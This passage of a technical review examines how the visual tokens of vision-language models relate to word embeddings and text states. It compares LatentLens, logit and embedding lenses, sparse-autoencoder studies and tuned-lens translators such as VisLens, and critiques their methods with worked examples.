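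Krojer and colleagues suspected that real photographs were too messy for visual tokens to match word embeddings cleanly, so they trained a model to list the colours in grids of coloured squares, in order. The visual tokens' nearest neighbours included few colour words, and fewer apt words than with natural photographs. They give no figures for this experiment, but the result fits the soft-prompt view.

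### Dependence on the language model

OLMo, LLaMA3 and Qwen2 were each paired with the same three encoders and trained the same way, so the differences in how readable their visual tokens were must come from the language models. As with the logit lens, more readable tokens didn't mean better captions. Qwen2's visual tokens were the least readable, but Qwen2 with CLIP had the highest caption rating of all nine pairs (7.08 out of 10).

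The projector may learn less word-like outputs for Qwen2, or the outputs may be equally informative but harder to read by comparing them with Qwen2's embedding matrix. The published examples slightly favour the second explanation. The visual tokens' nearest neighbours in Qwen2's matrix include many pieces of program code, and a fragment beginning "(translate" appears with two different encoders. Such repetition would be likely if a component shared by all patches dominated the comparison.

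The result for Molmo-72B also suggests that Qwen2's low scores aren't inevitable. Molmo-72B is built on Qwen2-72B, and the judge accepted 70% of its tokens with the embedding lens, by far the highest share among the six released models. Krojer and colleagues think this is probably due to an OLMo backbone, but Molmo-72B doesn't have one. Molmo's training also updated the language model, which may have brought image and word vectors closer together, as seems to have happened in ClipCap. That can't be the whole explanation, because the other released models' training also updated their language models, and they scored much lower.

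The idea has also been tested on speech. In *Transcribe, Translate, or Transliterate*, Ògúnrèmí, Manning and colleagues (2025) looked up the nearest word embeddings for the adapter outputs of three models that take spoken input, using 1,000 recorded utterances in each of 12 languages. They could make sense of up to half the spoken words, depending on the model and language. SALMONN and Qwen2-Audio, whose speech encoders come from OpenAI's Whisper, often produced English words with the meaning of the foreign ones, such as "died" for the French "mort". Phi-4-Multimodal produced English fragments that sounded like the original, such as "aris" and "ari" for "mari". Ògúnrèmí and colleagues suspect this difference comes from the encoders' training, because Whisper learned to translate speech and Phi-4's encoder learned only to transcribe it. Their test for sound is lenient, since a word passes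 if the nearest tokens together contain more than half of its sounds in the right order. *Interleaved Speech Language Models Latently Work In Text* (2026) also found spoken words in the speech tokens of models trained on interleaved speech and text, but mainly in the intermediate layers.

Qwen2-Audio uses a frozen Qwen2-7B, so vectors from another modality can match that model's word embeddings. The two studies didn't use quite the same lens, though. Ògúnrèmí and colleagues first subtracted the average word embedding $m$ from both vectors and ranked the vocabulary by

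$$\cos(q - m,\; e_j - m),$$

where $q$ is the speech vector. Neither of the image studies describes such a step.

Subtracting the average can change the top word. Write each word embedding as $e_j = m + t_j$. The ordinary cosine is then proportional to

$$\frac{q\cdot m + q\cdot t_j}{\lVert e_j\rVert}.$$

The term $q\cdot m$ is the same for every word, but it is divided by the length of the word's embedding, so it contributes more to the cosine when the embedding is short. Suppose that $m$ has length 0.2 and points in the same direction as $q$. The embedding of "dog" has length 1 and extends 0.3 in that direction, while a meaningless fragment has length 0.5 and extends 0.2. The ordinary cosines are 0.3 for "dog" and 0.4 for the fragment, so the fragment ranks higher although it has nothing in common with $q$ beyond the average. Subtracting $m$ from both embeddings gives "dog" a cosine of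 about 0.1 and the fragment 0. Repeating the test on the Qwen2 pairs with centred embeddings would show whether their low scores come from the projector or from this kind of effect.

### Projectors that mix word embeddings

Instead of testing whether visual tokens end up near word embeddings, one can build a projector that has no other choice. AlignVLM, which Masry, Rodriguez and colleagues introduced in 2025 for understanding documents, makes each visual token a weighted average of the language model's word embeddings. LangBridge, by Liao and colleagues (2025), also represents visual tokens as combinations of them. In AlignVLM, a trained network $g$ gives every vocabulary item a score for the encoder's output $v$, and a softmax turns the scores into weights:

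$$w = \mathrm{softmax}\big(g(v)\big), \qquad p = \sum_{j} w_j\, e_j .$$

Because the weights are positive and add up to 1, a visual token can't leave the region that the word embeddings enclose. It also can't be longer than the longest word embedding, which rules out the excess length seen in LLaVA-1.5. Masry and colleagues report better results on document tasks with this projector than with other kinds.

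The design guarantees that a visual token is a mixture of word embeddings, but not that the words fit the picture. Listing the words with the largest weights may therefore not reveal what the token represents. If the weights are spread evenly over the vocabulary, the token is just the average embedding, and its nearest word is unrelated to the picture.

The weights also can't be recovered from the token alone. A vocabulary has far more items than the vectors have dimensions, so many different mixtures give the same vector. If the embedding of "grey" lay halfway between those of "black" and "white", a token made of equal parts "black" and "white" would be identical to the embedding of "grey". The language model receives only the vector, not the weights. Interpreting a token by its largest weights can therefore give a different result from interpreting it by its nearest word embedding.

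The training loss does not reward choosing words that fit the image. If developers train the language model along with the projector, the two can develop an arbitrary code, such as a mixture of punctuation marks that stands for a dog. This is less likely with a frozen language model, because it already processes punctuation marks as punctuation. Showing that the weights describe the image would require comparing the top-weighted words with the image's patches, and with patches from other images as a control.

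Ovis has the same mathematical form but a different table. It computes

$$p = \sum_{k} w_k\, u_k ,$$

where the $u_k$ are rows of a separate visual embedding table that the model learns during training. The idea is to give images the same kind of input as text, a lookup in a table, with the difference that a patch can draw on several rows at once. The rows of this table don't stand for words and don't have to be anywhere near them. A visual token in Ovis therefore belongs to a vocabulary by construction, but that vocabulary has no words attached, and nothing in the design makes the embedding lens more likely to return an apt word than it would be with an ordinary projector.

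## Comparing visual tokens with words in context

The logit lens rarely returns a fitting word for visual tokens in early layers. Either the states don't yet contain anything nameable, or they contain it in a form that the unembedding can't decode. LatentLens helps decide between these explanations because it compares the same visual tokens with words in context.

### A library of words in phrases

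Krojer and colleagues took their text from Visual Genome, a dataset of short phrases people wrote to describe small regions of photographs. They ran 2.99 million of these phrases through a language model and stored contextual text states from eight layers: 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 24 and two near the end. To save space, they kept at most 20 randomly chosen states per vocabulary item in each layer. The phrases contain 26,862 vocabulary items, so the library holds at most about 537,000 states per layer. Each language model needs its own library because hidden states from different models aren't comparable.

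Let $r_{j,t}^{k}$ be the state of token $t$ in phrase $j$ after layer $k$. For a visual token $h_i^{\ell}$, LatentLens computes $\cos(h_i^{\ell},\, r_{j,t}^{k})$ for every stored state and returns the five closest words, each with its phrase. The search covers all eight layers at once, so a visual token at the input can match a text state from layer 16.

One of the phrases is about a large stone tower with gold clocks. When the language model processes it, the state at "clocks" draws on the earlier words through attention, so it represents clocks on a stone tower rather than clocks in general. The library can also hold other states for the same word, perhaps from a phrase about alarm clocks. Suppose a patch from a photograph of a church tower has a cosine similarity of 0.40 with the tower-clock state, 0.30 with the alarm-clock state and 0.25 with the state at "bench" in a phrase about a park.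 LatentLens ranks "clocks" first and shows the tower phrase with it. The embedding lens can't distinguish the two kinds of clock, because the embedding matrix has only one row for the word.

Context also helps with ambiguous words. For example, an image patch showing a tall building matched "stories" in a phrase about a building with many stories. Without the phrase, the word would suggest tales.

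The phrase was written about a different photograph, so its details can be wrong for the current image. Krojer and colleagues checked 50 readings that their GPT-5 judge had accepted. The words before the match improved the reading in 64% of cases, made no difference in 28% and were misleading in 8%. Misleading phrases are probably more common among all readings, since this sample contained only accepted ones. For the main scores, they gave the judge only the five words, as they did for the other two readouts. When given whole phrases, it tended to find far-fetched links to the image.

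### Scores on frozen and released models

LatentLens averaged 68% overall, against 32% for the embedding lens and 24% for the logit lens. LLaMA3 with SigLIP had the lowest logit-lens score, 7.1%, but scored 62.3% with LatentLens. In the nine frozen pairs, LatentLens mostly scored between 60 and 85% at every layer from the input onward, although some OLMo pairs fell to about 53% at the last layer. The early layers therefore contain content that the logit lens does not reveal.

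The released models vary much more.

| Released model | Tokens interpretable with LatentLens, average over layers |
|---|---|
| Molmo-7B-D | 86% |
| Molmo-72B | 78% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B and LLaVA-1.5-7B | 55 to 62% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B and LLaVA-NeXT-34B | 33 to 35% |

These six average about 58%, so the nine frozen pairs must average about 75% for the overall figure to be 68%. The headline result therefore depends heavily on models that Krojer and colleagues trained for the study. They also claim in the abstract that most visual tokens are interpretable in all models and layers, which can't be true of the two models in the last row. They leave the cause of those low scores open, but size alone doesn't explain them, because Molmo-72B is larger than either model.

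LatentLens also found fitting words for most tokens from DINOv2, the encoder trained on images without text. With LLaMA3, DINOv2 even scored higher than SigLIP (77.4% against 62.3%), although its captions were much worse. DINOv2's words may be less specific, since the judge can accept both exact and generic matches. On a picture of written text, CLIP's tokens matched the exact words shown, while DINOv2's matched generic words such as "screenshot". An encoder apparently doesn't need training on language for its tokens to match words, but language still influenced the result because the projector learned from captions in every pair of encoder and language model.

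The library can be much smaller without much loss. The full library takes up about 26 GB per language model, and a hundredth of it takes up 250 MB. Krojer and colleagues repeated the test with random samples of the stored states, using three pairs at four layers. The judge accepted 71.6% of tokens with the full library, 72.5% with a tenth of it, 67.3% with a hundredth, and 58.4% with a thousandth, which is no more than a few thousand states. The score therefore measures whether a token matches roughly the right kind of word. A larger library makes the description more precise, but the score barely reflects this.

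### Which kinds of training produce the match

Krojer and colleagues trained several variants of OLMo with CLIP to find out what the match depends on. For each variant, they also counted how many of a token's five closest words were the same as in the original model.

| Variant | Tokens interpretable | Closest words shared with the original (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 72.3% | |
| Different random seed | 72.7% | 2.5 |
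| Linear projector | 72.1% | 2.1 |
| One-sentence captions | 69.8% | 1.8 |
| Language model also trained | 77.8% | 1.9 |
| Location task instead of captions | 38.1% | 0.0 |
| Location task, language model also trained | 42.1% | 0.0 |

The linear projector did as well as the three-layer network. A linear map can only rotate, stretch and squash the encoder's vectors, so CLIP's patch vectors must already be arranged somewhat like the language model's word vectors. Krojer and colleagues tested this only with CLIP, whose training on captions makes such a similarity less surprising. Repeating the test with DINOv2, which is trained without captions, would better show whether the similarity comes from the pictures themselves.

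Changing only the random seed replaced half of the closest words. Krojer and colleagues describe the replacements as very similar in meaning. The general content of a reading is therefore probably reliable, but the choice between words like "tower" and "steeple" may be due to chance in training.

In the location task, the model had to answer "top" or "bottom" when asked where an object was. Nothing in this task trains the projector to preserve what the object is, and the score fell by about half. Learning to write captions therefore matters for the match, since training on just any task that uses the image isn't enough.

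Krojer and colleagues also repeated the training of the original model and saved the projector at four points.

| Training steps | Input and layer 1 | Layers 2 to 31 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.3% | 11.3% |
| 1,000 | 67.0% | 17.0% |
| 6,000 | 75.4% | 75.0% |
| 12,000 | 71.0% | 71.4% |

They conclude that alignment forms at the input and later spreads to the deeper layers. But the language model was frozen, so its deeper layers couldn't learn, and only the projector's output changed. At 1,000 steps, the language model's early layers turned readable vectors into unreadable ones, and by 6,000 steps they no longer did. This may be because the visual tokens' vectors grew longer during training, so each layer changed their direction less. Measuring the norms at the four saved points would test this guess.

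### The mid-layer leap

Because the library covers several layers, LatentLens also shows which layer's text a visual token resembles most. In OLMo with SigLIP, visual tokens at the input found most of their closest text states in layer 8, even though the library starts at layer 1. Krojer and colleagues call this the mid-layer leap. From layer 8 onward, visual tokens in this pair matched text from their own layer. In Qwen2 with SigLIP, visual tokens from every layer matched text from layer 16.

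All six released models also showed a leap, so freezing the language model isn't the cause. The leap was shorter in Qwen2-VL-7B, where visual tokens matched text from layer 4 at the input and text from their own layer from layer 1 onward.

Krojer and colleagues explain both the leap and the slow drift of visual tokens by saying that the vision encoder has already supplied the kind of context that a word acquires over several layers. Visual tokens then stay close to mid-layer text because they drift slowly.

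This is plausible, but a shared offset could also produce a leap. Suppose that every state is the sum of a part common to its layer and modality, with length 3, and a part specific to its content, with length 1, and that common and specific parts are at right angles. The cosine between a visual token and a text state is then

$$\frac{9\,c_{\text{common}} + c_{\text{specific}}}{10},$$

where the two $c$ terms are the cosines between the common parts and between the specific parts.

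| Text layer | $c_{\text{common}}$ | $c_{\text{specific}}$ | Overall cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.17 |
| 8 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.31 |

LatentLens would pick layer 8, even though the content matches twice as well in layer 1. The word it returned could still be right, because the common part is the same for all words within a layer and doesn't affect their ranking. So the leap could be partly an artefact even if the words are right. The Qwen2 pair that always matched layer 16 looks most like this. Subtracting each layer's average text state, and the average visual token, before the search would separate the two explanations.

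*What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* reaches a similar conclusion about the middle layers from vector lengths. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the visual tokens that carry image-specific content enter the model with lengths closer to those of text vectors in the middle layers than to those of word embeddings. This is weak evidence of similar content, since vectors of the same length can point in different directions. The researchers also shortened the visual tokens to a hundredth of their length. The early layers then changed them about as much as they change text, but the model understood images less well. The paper takes this as a sign that the projector lengthens its outputs to bypass the early layers. However, an average visual token in LLaVA-1.5 would then have a length of 0.4, less than half that of a word embedding, and the model had not been trained on such inputs. The models that Li and colleagues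 trained with visual tokens of text length did better than the standard ones, which makes a useful bypass less likely.

The stronger evidence comes from retraining the model so that visual tokens enter the language model at a later layer. The average score over 12 benchmarks was 52.7 for the standard model, 53.3 when visual tokens entered at layer 5, 51.9 at layer 8 and 51.3 at layer 10. Visual tokens therefore don't need to pass through the first few layers. This doesn't show that an ordinary projector already produces mid-layer states, because the retrained projectors could adapt to their new entry point. Entering at layer 8 also scored lower than entering at layer 5, which would be surprising if layer 8 were the natural entry point.

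### Pictures synthesised from text states

In *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*, Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026) tested early alignment in the opposite direction, by starting from a word's hidden state and searching for a picture whose visual tokens matched it. If an independent model recognises the picture as the thing the word names, the text state must correspond to visual content at that layer.

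They first removed the offsets. From the word's state $h_w^{\ell}$ they subtracted $b_{\text{text}}^{\ell}$, the average state of 100 other words, and from each visual token they subtracted $b_{\text{img}}^{\ell}$, the average token of a plain grey image. They then adjusted the pixels of an image $I$ to maximise

$$\cos\Big(\sum_i \alpha_i\big(h_i^{\ell}(I) - b_{\text{img}}^{\ell}\big),\; h_w^{\ell} - b_{\text{text}}^{\ell}\Big).$$

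The weights $\alpha_i$ favour patches that already resemble the word and patches near the centre.

Adjusting pixels freely would probably produce noise that happens to satisfy the formula. To prevent this, Wybitul and colleagues built each picture by layering images of different resolutions, from 8 by 8 to 448 by 448 pixels, and added random shifts and noise at every step. They did this for more than 100 words at seven of the 34 layers of Gemma 3 4B, an adapter-based model from Google, and asked GPT-5 to name what each picture showed.

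When GPT-5 knew the category, it recognised more than 50% of the animals, 70% of the seasons, 50% of the activities and 30% of the celebrations at layer 1. Wybitul and colleagues say that guessing can't explain these figures because most categories have dozens of possible answers. But there are only four seasons, so guessing would get 25% of those right. Without the category, only animals were reliably recognisable, at about 45%, and that figure is rough because the test had only ten animals. GPT-5 failed to recognise famous people and nationalities at every layer.

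Many pictures contained the written word itself. This is still a match between image and text, but it may reflect the model's ability to read rather than a link between the word and what the thing looks like.

A failure to produce a recognisable picture is weak evidence that alignment is lost, because the optimisation may have failed instead. This could explain why recognition fell to almost zero at layers 15 and 20, in the middle of Gemma 3. Recognition didn't fall for animals in InternVL3-8B, so a general loss of alignment in the middle layers is unlikely.

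A simpler test with real photographs supports the early alignment. Wybitul and colleagues compared the states of the words "apple" and "orange" with 100 pictures of each fruit. In the early layers of Gemma 3, each word was closer to pictures of its own fruit. In roughly layers 15 to 22, whether image and text seemed to match depended on the measure. When the researchers averaged the patches, both words were closer to white noise than to any photograph, but when they used only the closest patch, each word again matched its own fruit better.

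Wybitul et al. and Krojer et al. agree that alignment starts early. But Wybitul et al. found that Gemma's early-layer visual tokens shared content with text from the same layer, while Krojer et al. used LatentLens and found that input visual tokens were closest to text from later layers. Both results can hold, because a visual token can match text from layer 1 well enough to identify an animal and still be closer to text from layer 8.

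### Later alignment in a sparse-autoencoder study

In *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) place alignment much later. They connected CLIP to Gemma-2-2B, a 26-layer language model, and trained only a linear projector. They then examined the visual tokens with sparse autoencoders that other researchers had trained on Gemma's text states.

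A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. These directions are called features, and many have a description, such as "mentions of dogs". Because the autoencoders learned from text, a visual token that resembles text should be easy to rebuild from a few features. For $N$ visual tokens $v_i$ and their rebuilt versions $\hat v_i$, the error at a layer is

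$$E = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert v_i - \hat v_i\rVert^2 .$$

Venhoff and colleagues also measured the share of features that were active. As a third test, they took the three most active features for each picture, left out very common ones, and had GPT-4o judge whether any of the features' descriptions matched something in the picture. For comparison, they ran the autoencoders on text with the same information.

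All three measures converged at about layer 18. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that visual tokens are fully mapped onto language features there and misaligned in earlier layers.

The error formula doesn't correct for the length (norm) of the vector. If a text state has length 1 and the rebuilt version misses it by 0.3, the squared error is 0.09. A visual token ten times as long, rebuilt with the same relative accuracy, has a squared error of 9. Length can also affect the number of active features, because a feature becomes active when its score passes a threshold, and a longer vector raises many scores. If visual tokens in this model start out much longer than text states, as in the other adapter-based models with published norms, both measures could improve with depth only because text states grow. Dividing the error by $\lVert v_i\rVert^2$ would correct the error for length, but not the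 feature count.

The feature descriptions are better evidence for late alignment because they concern content. But the test uses only the three most active features per picture, and these are more likely to come from long tokens. If those tokens carry little content, as some long tokens in LLaVA-1.5 do, the test could miss relevant features elsewhere in the picture.

*Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025), a smaller study of LLaVA-1.5, found that pictures and text about the same class of object shared many of their most active features for most of the classes examined. The paper presents this result as preliminary and qualitative, so it does little to settle where alignment begins.

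### Reasons for the different results

The three main studies ask different questions about the vectors.

| Method | Text used for comparison | Shared offset removed? | Where image and text match |
|---|---|---|---|
| LatentLens | The closest of many states from eight layers | No | From the input |
| Picture synthesis | One word's state from the same layer | Yes | From layer 1 |
| Sparse autoencoders | Features of text states from the same layer | No | Around layer 18 of 26 |

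The mid-layer leap alone would cause early misalignment in an autoencoder study. If a visual token at layer 1 resembles text from layer 8, an autoencoder trained on layer-1 text will reconstruct it badly, however word-like it is. So the early-layer results of Venhoff and colleagues don't contradict LatentLens. But the leap doesn't fully explain the late convergence. Layers 8 to 16 are a quarter to halfway through a 32-layer model, while layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B is more than two-thirds of the way through. Running a mid-layer autoencoder on visual tokens at the input would show how much of the early error comes from using the wrong layer.

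A large offset between image and text vectors also raises an autoencoder's error, even when the rest matches perfectly, because the autoencoder has to rebuild the whole vector. Wybitul and colleagues subtract the offset first, and LatentLens only requires one text state to be closer than the others. A visual token can therefore have a high reconstruction error and still have an apt nearest word.

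Differences between the models may also contribute. The model that Venhoff and colleagues trained was fairly weak, scoring 39.6% on the question-answering test GQA, compared with 62.0% for LLaVA-1.5-7B. Frozen weights and a linear projector can't be the main cause, because OLMo with CLIP had both and its visual tokens still matched text from the input onward. No study seems to have applied all three methods to one model.

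The evidence favours early alignment in the sense that visual tokens share content with text, which is what matters for reading them as words. Results from two methods with different weaknesses support it, and the main evidence against it is partly confounded by length and by the choice of layer. Visual tokens may still lie apart from text states, and the autoencoder's text features may not describe them completely.

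### Chance, generic words and the choice of phrases

Every visual token has a nearest neighbour, even if the match is meaningless, so the LatentLens score needs a baseline. The barely trained projector's 12% is how often the library's words fit a picture when the visual tokens carry almost no information. That is a useful lower limit, but a trained model could score higher without describing the patch, for instance by returning "background" everywhere, since that word fits most photographs. Among the related but not directly visible words that the judge accepted in ten of the models, "foreground", "background" and "backdrop" were the most frequent.

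The location task gives a rough idea of how high such words can score. Its visual tokens scored 38% with "upper", "background", "outside" and a few others. Some of these may be correct, since "upper" is true of a patch at the top of the picture, but they don't name anything in the patch. LLaVA-NeXT-34B and Qwen2.5-VL-32B scored slightly lower, at 33 to 35%, which is not good evidence of object content unless the words are specific. In most models they seem to be, since about two-thirds or more of the accepted words named something visible in the patch. The most common were colours and objects such as "windows". A stricter test would show the judge the words from one picture with a patch from another.

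The comparison with the other two readouts also isn't completely fair. Visual Genome contains the words people use to describe photographs, while a model's vocabulary also contains program code, word fragments and words from many languages. LatentLens therefore benefits from something like the closed word lists that raised the logit lens's hit rate. It also returns whole words, which are easier to accept than fragments. The 12% baseline shows that the word list isn't enough on its own, but the list could still help by removing wrong answers that would otherwise rank above the right one. Restricting all three readouts to the same complete words would show how much of the gap between 68% and 24% comes from context.

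The choice of phrases also affects what LatentLens can return. Nouns make up 45 to 50% of the closest words, and Krojer and colleagues acknowledge that this may reflect Visual Genome's focus on objects. A picture from a field that the phrases don't cover, such as a medical scan, can only match everyday words. Even for ordinary pictures, the closest phrase in the set is often not the best possible one. For 20 visual tokens, Krojer and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite the matching phrases over six rounds and kept the closest versions. The cosine similarity rose in 17 cases, and the average increase over all 20 was 0.017. In seven cases a different word became the closest match, as when "meats" replaced "beef" for a sign, so a small lead over the next word is weak evidence that the top word is the best match.

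The method has also worked outside the original study, with one adjustment. *Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics* built libraries for four models and found that some of the closest text states, mainly in the middle layers of Qwen3-VL-8B, belonged to blank spaces. The researchers skipped these and used the next real words. Their own readout, which uses attention heads involved in reading text, matched or outscored LatentLens on all four models. Words in context are therefore a good reference for visual tokens, but not the only one.

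Krojer and colleagues make a stronger claim in a summary for general readers. They say their results proved their hypothesis that a language model can make sense of images only by translating them into meaningful words. The results show that most visual tokens in most of their models resemble words in context. This doesn't rule out other ways of using an image, and a token can resemble a word without the model treating it as one.

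## Learned translators for visual tokens

LatentLens gets better readings by comparing visual tokens with different text. A tuned lens instead changes the visual token's hidden state with a small trained map, the translator, and then applies the logit lens with the model's own unembedding. Two studies trained translators on visual tokens, and their results seem to conflict. Krojer and colleagues found little or no gain over the plain logit lens, but *VisLens* (He, Kim and Akata, 2026) recovered object names from the projector's output almost as often as from the final layer.

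### Training a tuned lens

In the form that Belrose and colleagues introduced for text, each layer has its own translator, which adds an affine correction (a linear map plus a constant vector) to the hidden state:

$$\hat h = h + Wh + b.$$

Training starts from $\hat h = h$, which is the plain logit lens. It then adjusts $W$ and $b$ so that the word distribution $q$ decoded from $\hat h$ matches the distribution $p$ that the model itself produces at the same position after its final layer. The loss is the KL divergence

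$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_{w} p(w)\log\frac{p(w)}{q(w)},$$

which is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The model stays frozen, and nobody has to label anything, because the final-layer distribution acts as the teacher.

The model's final state is a good teacher on text, but the usual training loss doesn't include that state at image positions. A translator trained there learns to reproduce the teacher's output whether or not that output describes the patch.

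Suppose that at a patch showing a bench, the plain lens at a middle layer gives "bench" 60%, a comma 10% and other words 30%. At the final layer, "bench" gets 10% and the comma 60%. The KL divergence is then about 0.9. The translator can reduce it to zero only by ranking the comma first, so as it gets better at matching the final layer, its output describes the patch less well.

A translator also fits the kind of input it is trained on. *Indic-TunedLens* (2026) trains an affine translator on Indian languages instead of English. Both image studies trained their translators only at image positions.

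### Affine translators on four frozen pairs

Krojer and colleagues trained affine translators for four of their nine frozen pairs: the three with the lowest logit-lens scores and the one with the highest. They used 2,000 images with about 1.15 million visual tokens and followed the recipe for text as closely as they could. That recipe penalizes large weights, which pulls each translator towards leaving the state unchanged. The table shows the share of visual tokens that the GPT-5 judge accepted, averaged over layers.

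| Language model and encoder | Plain logit lens | With affine translators |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3 + SigLIP | 7.1% | 8.9% |
| LLaMA3 + DINOv2 | 7.2% | 6.4% |
| Qwen2 + SigLIP | 10.8% | 7.4% |
| OLMo + CLIP | 34.3% | 25.2% |

The changes in the first two rows are small enough to be noise. The average for OLMo combines two opposite effects. The translators improved the readings in the early layers, as intended, but lowered the score by 31 to 44 percentage points at layers 24 to 31, where the plain lens works best on OLMo.

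### Small networks in VisLens

He et al. developed VisLens to answer questions about small details in large pictures. It decodes words at every image position and looks for those that match the nouns in the question. It then crops the matching region and gives it to the model along with the original picture. Decoding from an early layer saves time because VisLens can find the region before the model finishes processing the whole picture.

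Their translator is a small neural network instead of an affine map:

$$g(h) = h + \mathrm{MLP}(h).$$

The network has a narrow middle layer and starts close to zero, so training again begins near the plain logit lens. The loss is the same KL divergence, applied only at image positions. The study covers the released models LLaVA-OneVision-7B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B.

To find the best layer to read from, He and colleagues tested the translators on small objects in COCO photographs. They counted an object as detected if its name or a synonym was among the top words at any image position overlapping the object. They also measured how often the resulting crop contained the whole object and, on average, how much of the object's bounding box it covered.

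| State that the lens reads | Object detected | Crop contains whole object | Share of box covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projector output | 0.567 | 0.390 | 0.641 |
| After layer 1 | 0.571 | 0.385 | 0.635 |
| After layer 8 | 0.562 | 0.387 | 0.636 |
| After layer 15 | 0.569 | 0.384 | 0.631 |
| After layer 22 | 0.570 | 0.386 | 0.632 |
| Final layer, no translator | 0.582 | 0.393 | 0.653 |

The detection rates have no chance baseline, so some hits may come from common words such as "person". The test also leaves out the plain logit lens at the early layers, so it doesn't show how much the translators improve on that lens. He and colleagues don't say which of the three models the figures come from or which images they used for training.

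The crops help, so some of the decoded words must be in the right place. On V\*Bench, a set of questions about small details, the crops raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 64.9% to 74.3% and that of the other two models by 8 to 10 points. He and colleagues also tried crops from SAM 3, a separate model that outlines objects by name, and with these Qwen2.5-VL-7B reached 71.2%. SAM 3 often found nothing to crop, while VisLens produced a crop for more than 90% of the questions. A closer look at any part of the picture might also help a little, and the study did not test randomly placed crops of the same size.

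### Reasons for the different results

The two studies judged the translators by different standards. Krojer and colleagues compared them with the plain lens at the same layer, while He and colleagues compared them with the final-layer readout that served as the teacher. The results may not conflict, because a translator that perfectly copied a poor teacher would fail the first comparison and pass the second.

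This probably explains the three pairs with low scores. The plain logit lens never improved in the late layers of those same three pairs, which suggests that their final-layer readouts were also poor. A translator trained to match poor readouts would not be expected to find many apt words.

VisLens's failures show the same dependence on the teacher. One question was about a broom in a picture, but the translated states gave "branches", "trees", "leaves" and "shovel", and the model's final layer gave "gardening", "leaves", "branches", "handle" and "shovel". For another picture, both readouts described a person's surroundings, with words such as "trees", instead of the person.

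Scoring also affects the comparison, in both directions. GPT-5 applied a more lenient standard than requiring an object's name, but it judged randomly chosen tokens one at a time, while VisLens needs only one successful position per object. If an object overlaps four image positions that succeed independently, a success rate of about 20% per position is enough for a detection rate of 0.58.

Another possible reason is that the VisLens study used language models already trained on images, whereas Krojer and colleagues kept theirs frozen. Training on images could bring the final states at image positions closer to words. The evidence for this is weak, because the plain logit lens didn't do much better on released models than on the frozen pairs.

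The form of the translator could matter most in the early layers, where it has the most to correct. If the translators of He and colleagues can do more than a full affine translator, the reason is probably that they are nonlinear, since they have fewer parameters. He and colleagues put theirs at about 0.05% of an 8-billion-parameter model, or 4 million. A full affine translator has about $d^2 + d$ parameters for states of dimension $d$, as *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (2026) notes, which comes to 12.8 million for $d = 3{,}584$, the width of Qwen2-7B.

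Most of these reasons don't explain the collapse in OLMo's late layers. A lack of expressive power can't be the cause, because an affine translator that leaves $W$ and $b$ at their starting value of zero exactly reproduces the plain lens's good results at these layers. The frozen language model and the open judgement don't explain the collapse either, because both were the same for the plain and the tuned lens.

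A poor teacher could explain it, as in the example of the bench, but only if OLMo's final readout is much worse than the readouts just before it. Since the score fell by at least 31 points at layer 31, the plain lens must have scored at least 31% there, one layer before the end. Readouts could worsen that late. Wei and colleagues saw caption words fade in the last layers of another model, though they didn't report a sudden loss. Krojer and colleagues don't give a score for OLMo's final readout.

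The translators may also have trained badly, since the training recipe was developed for text and visual tokens have different lengths and directions. The KL divergence between the translators' outputs and their teacher's on new images would distinguish the two explanations. A low divergence would mean that the translators matched the teacher and the problem was in the teacher's outputs, while a high one would mean that the training failed. Krojer and colleagues report only the judge's scores.

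### The flat curve across layers

In the VisLens experiment, the detection rate hardly depends on which layer the translator reads. The translator processes each position separately, so at the projector output it reads a single visual token, before the language model's attention has brought in anything from other patches. Its detection rate there was still 97% of the rate at the final layer. Attention between patches inside the language model therefore seems to add little to the object names recovered from the final layer.

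The language model may add even less than the remaining 3%. By layer 22, it has had many chances to combine patches, but the translator there scored 0.570, against 0.567 at the input. If missing context caused the gap to the final layer's 0.582, the gap should have narrowed more by then, so imperfect translators are a more likely cause.

These are total rates, however, so the translators and the final layer may detect different objects. Attention could add some names and remove others without changing the total. He and colleagues also don't say how many objects were in the test, so differences of a percentage point could be noise.

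The vision encoder has already combined information from different patches, so the result doesn't mean that one can name a patch without seeing the rest of the picture. The flat curve suggests that the language model doesn't need to repeat this work for object names.

The result may differ for content spread over many patches. He et al. found VisLens less reliable on diagrams, where one patch may contain only a digit or a piece of an arrow. The decoded words then describe the fragments instead of the concept in the question. A test with charts or lines of text could produce a curve that rises with depth.

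### A change of basis or a classifier

He and colleagues claim that a translator learns only a change of basis and no new knowledge about the task. Strictly, a change of basis is an invertible linear map, which writes the same vector in different coordinates. If a translator did nothing else, visual tokens would already have the structure of the final states when they left the projector, and the logit lens would fail in early layers only because it uses the wrong coordinates.

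But a nonlinear translator can do more. Suppose the projector places poodles at $x = 1$ along some direction, greyhounds at $x = -1$ and cats at $x = 0$. After an affine map, the score for "dog" minus the score for "cat" has the form $\alpha x + \beta$ (ignoring the final normalisation). Its value at 0 is the average of its values at 1 and $-1$, so if "dog" scores higher for both breeds, it must also score higher for cats. A small nonlinear network can compute $|x|$ and label all three correctly, but it would then have learned to classify the animals by grouping two breeds under one word.

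This can happen without human labels, because the teacher's word distributions also serve as labels, one for every visual token in the training images. A high score from an early state doesn't prove that the state is word-like, since a network can also be trained to output "dog" from raw pixels, which are not words in another basis.

The most direct way to tell whether the translator is a change of basis or a classifier would be to test it on concepts absent from its training. One could leave out all pictures of zebras, and any positions where the teacher gives "zebra" a noticeable probability, then check whether zebra patches decode correctly. A change of basis learned from other objects should still work for zebras, while a classifier would have had no chance to learn the category. He et al. used held-out COCO objects but report no test on categories missing from the translator's training.

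Training affine and nonlinear translators with the same number of parameters on the same model and images would also help, since neither study trained both kinds. If the affine translators did equally well, there would be no reason to suspect nonlinear classification.

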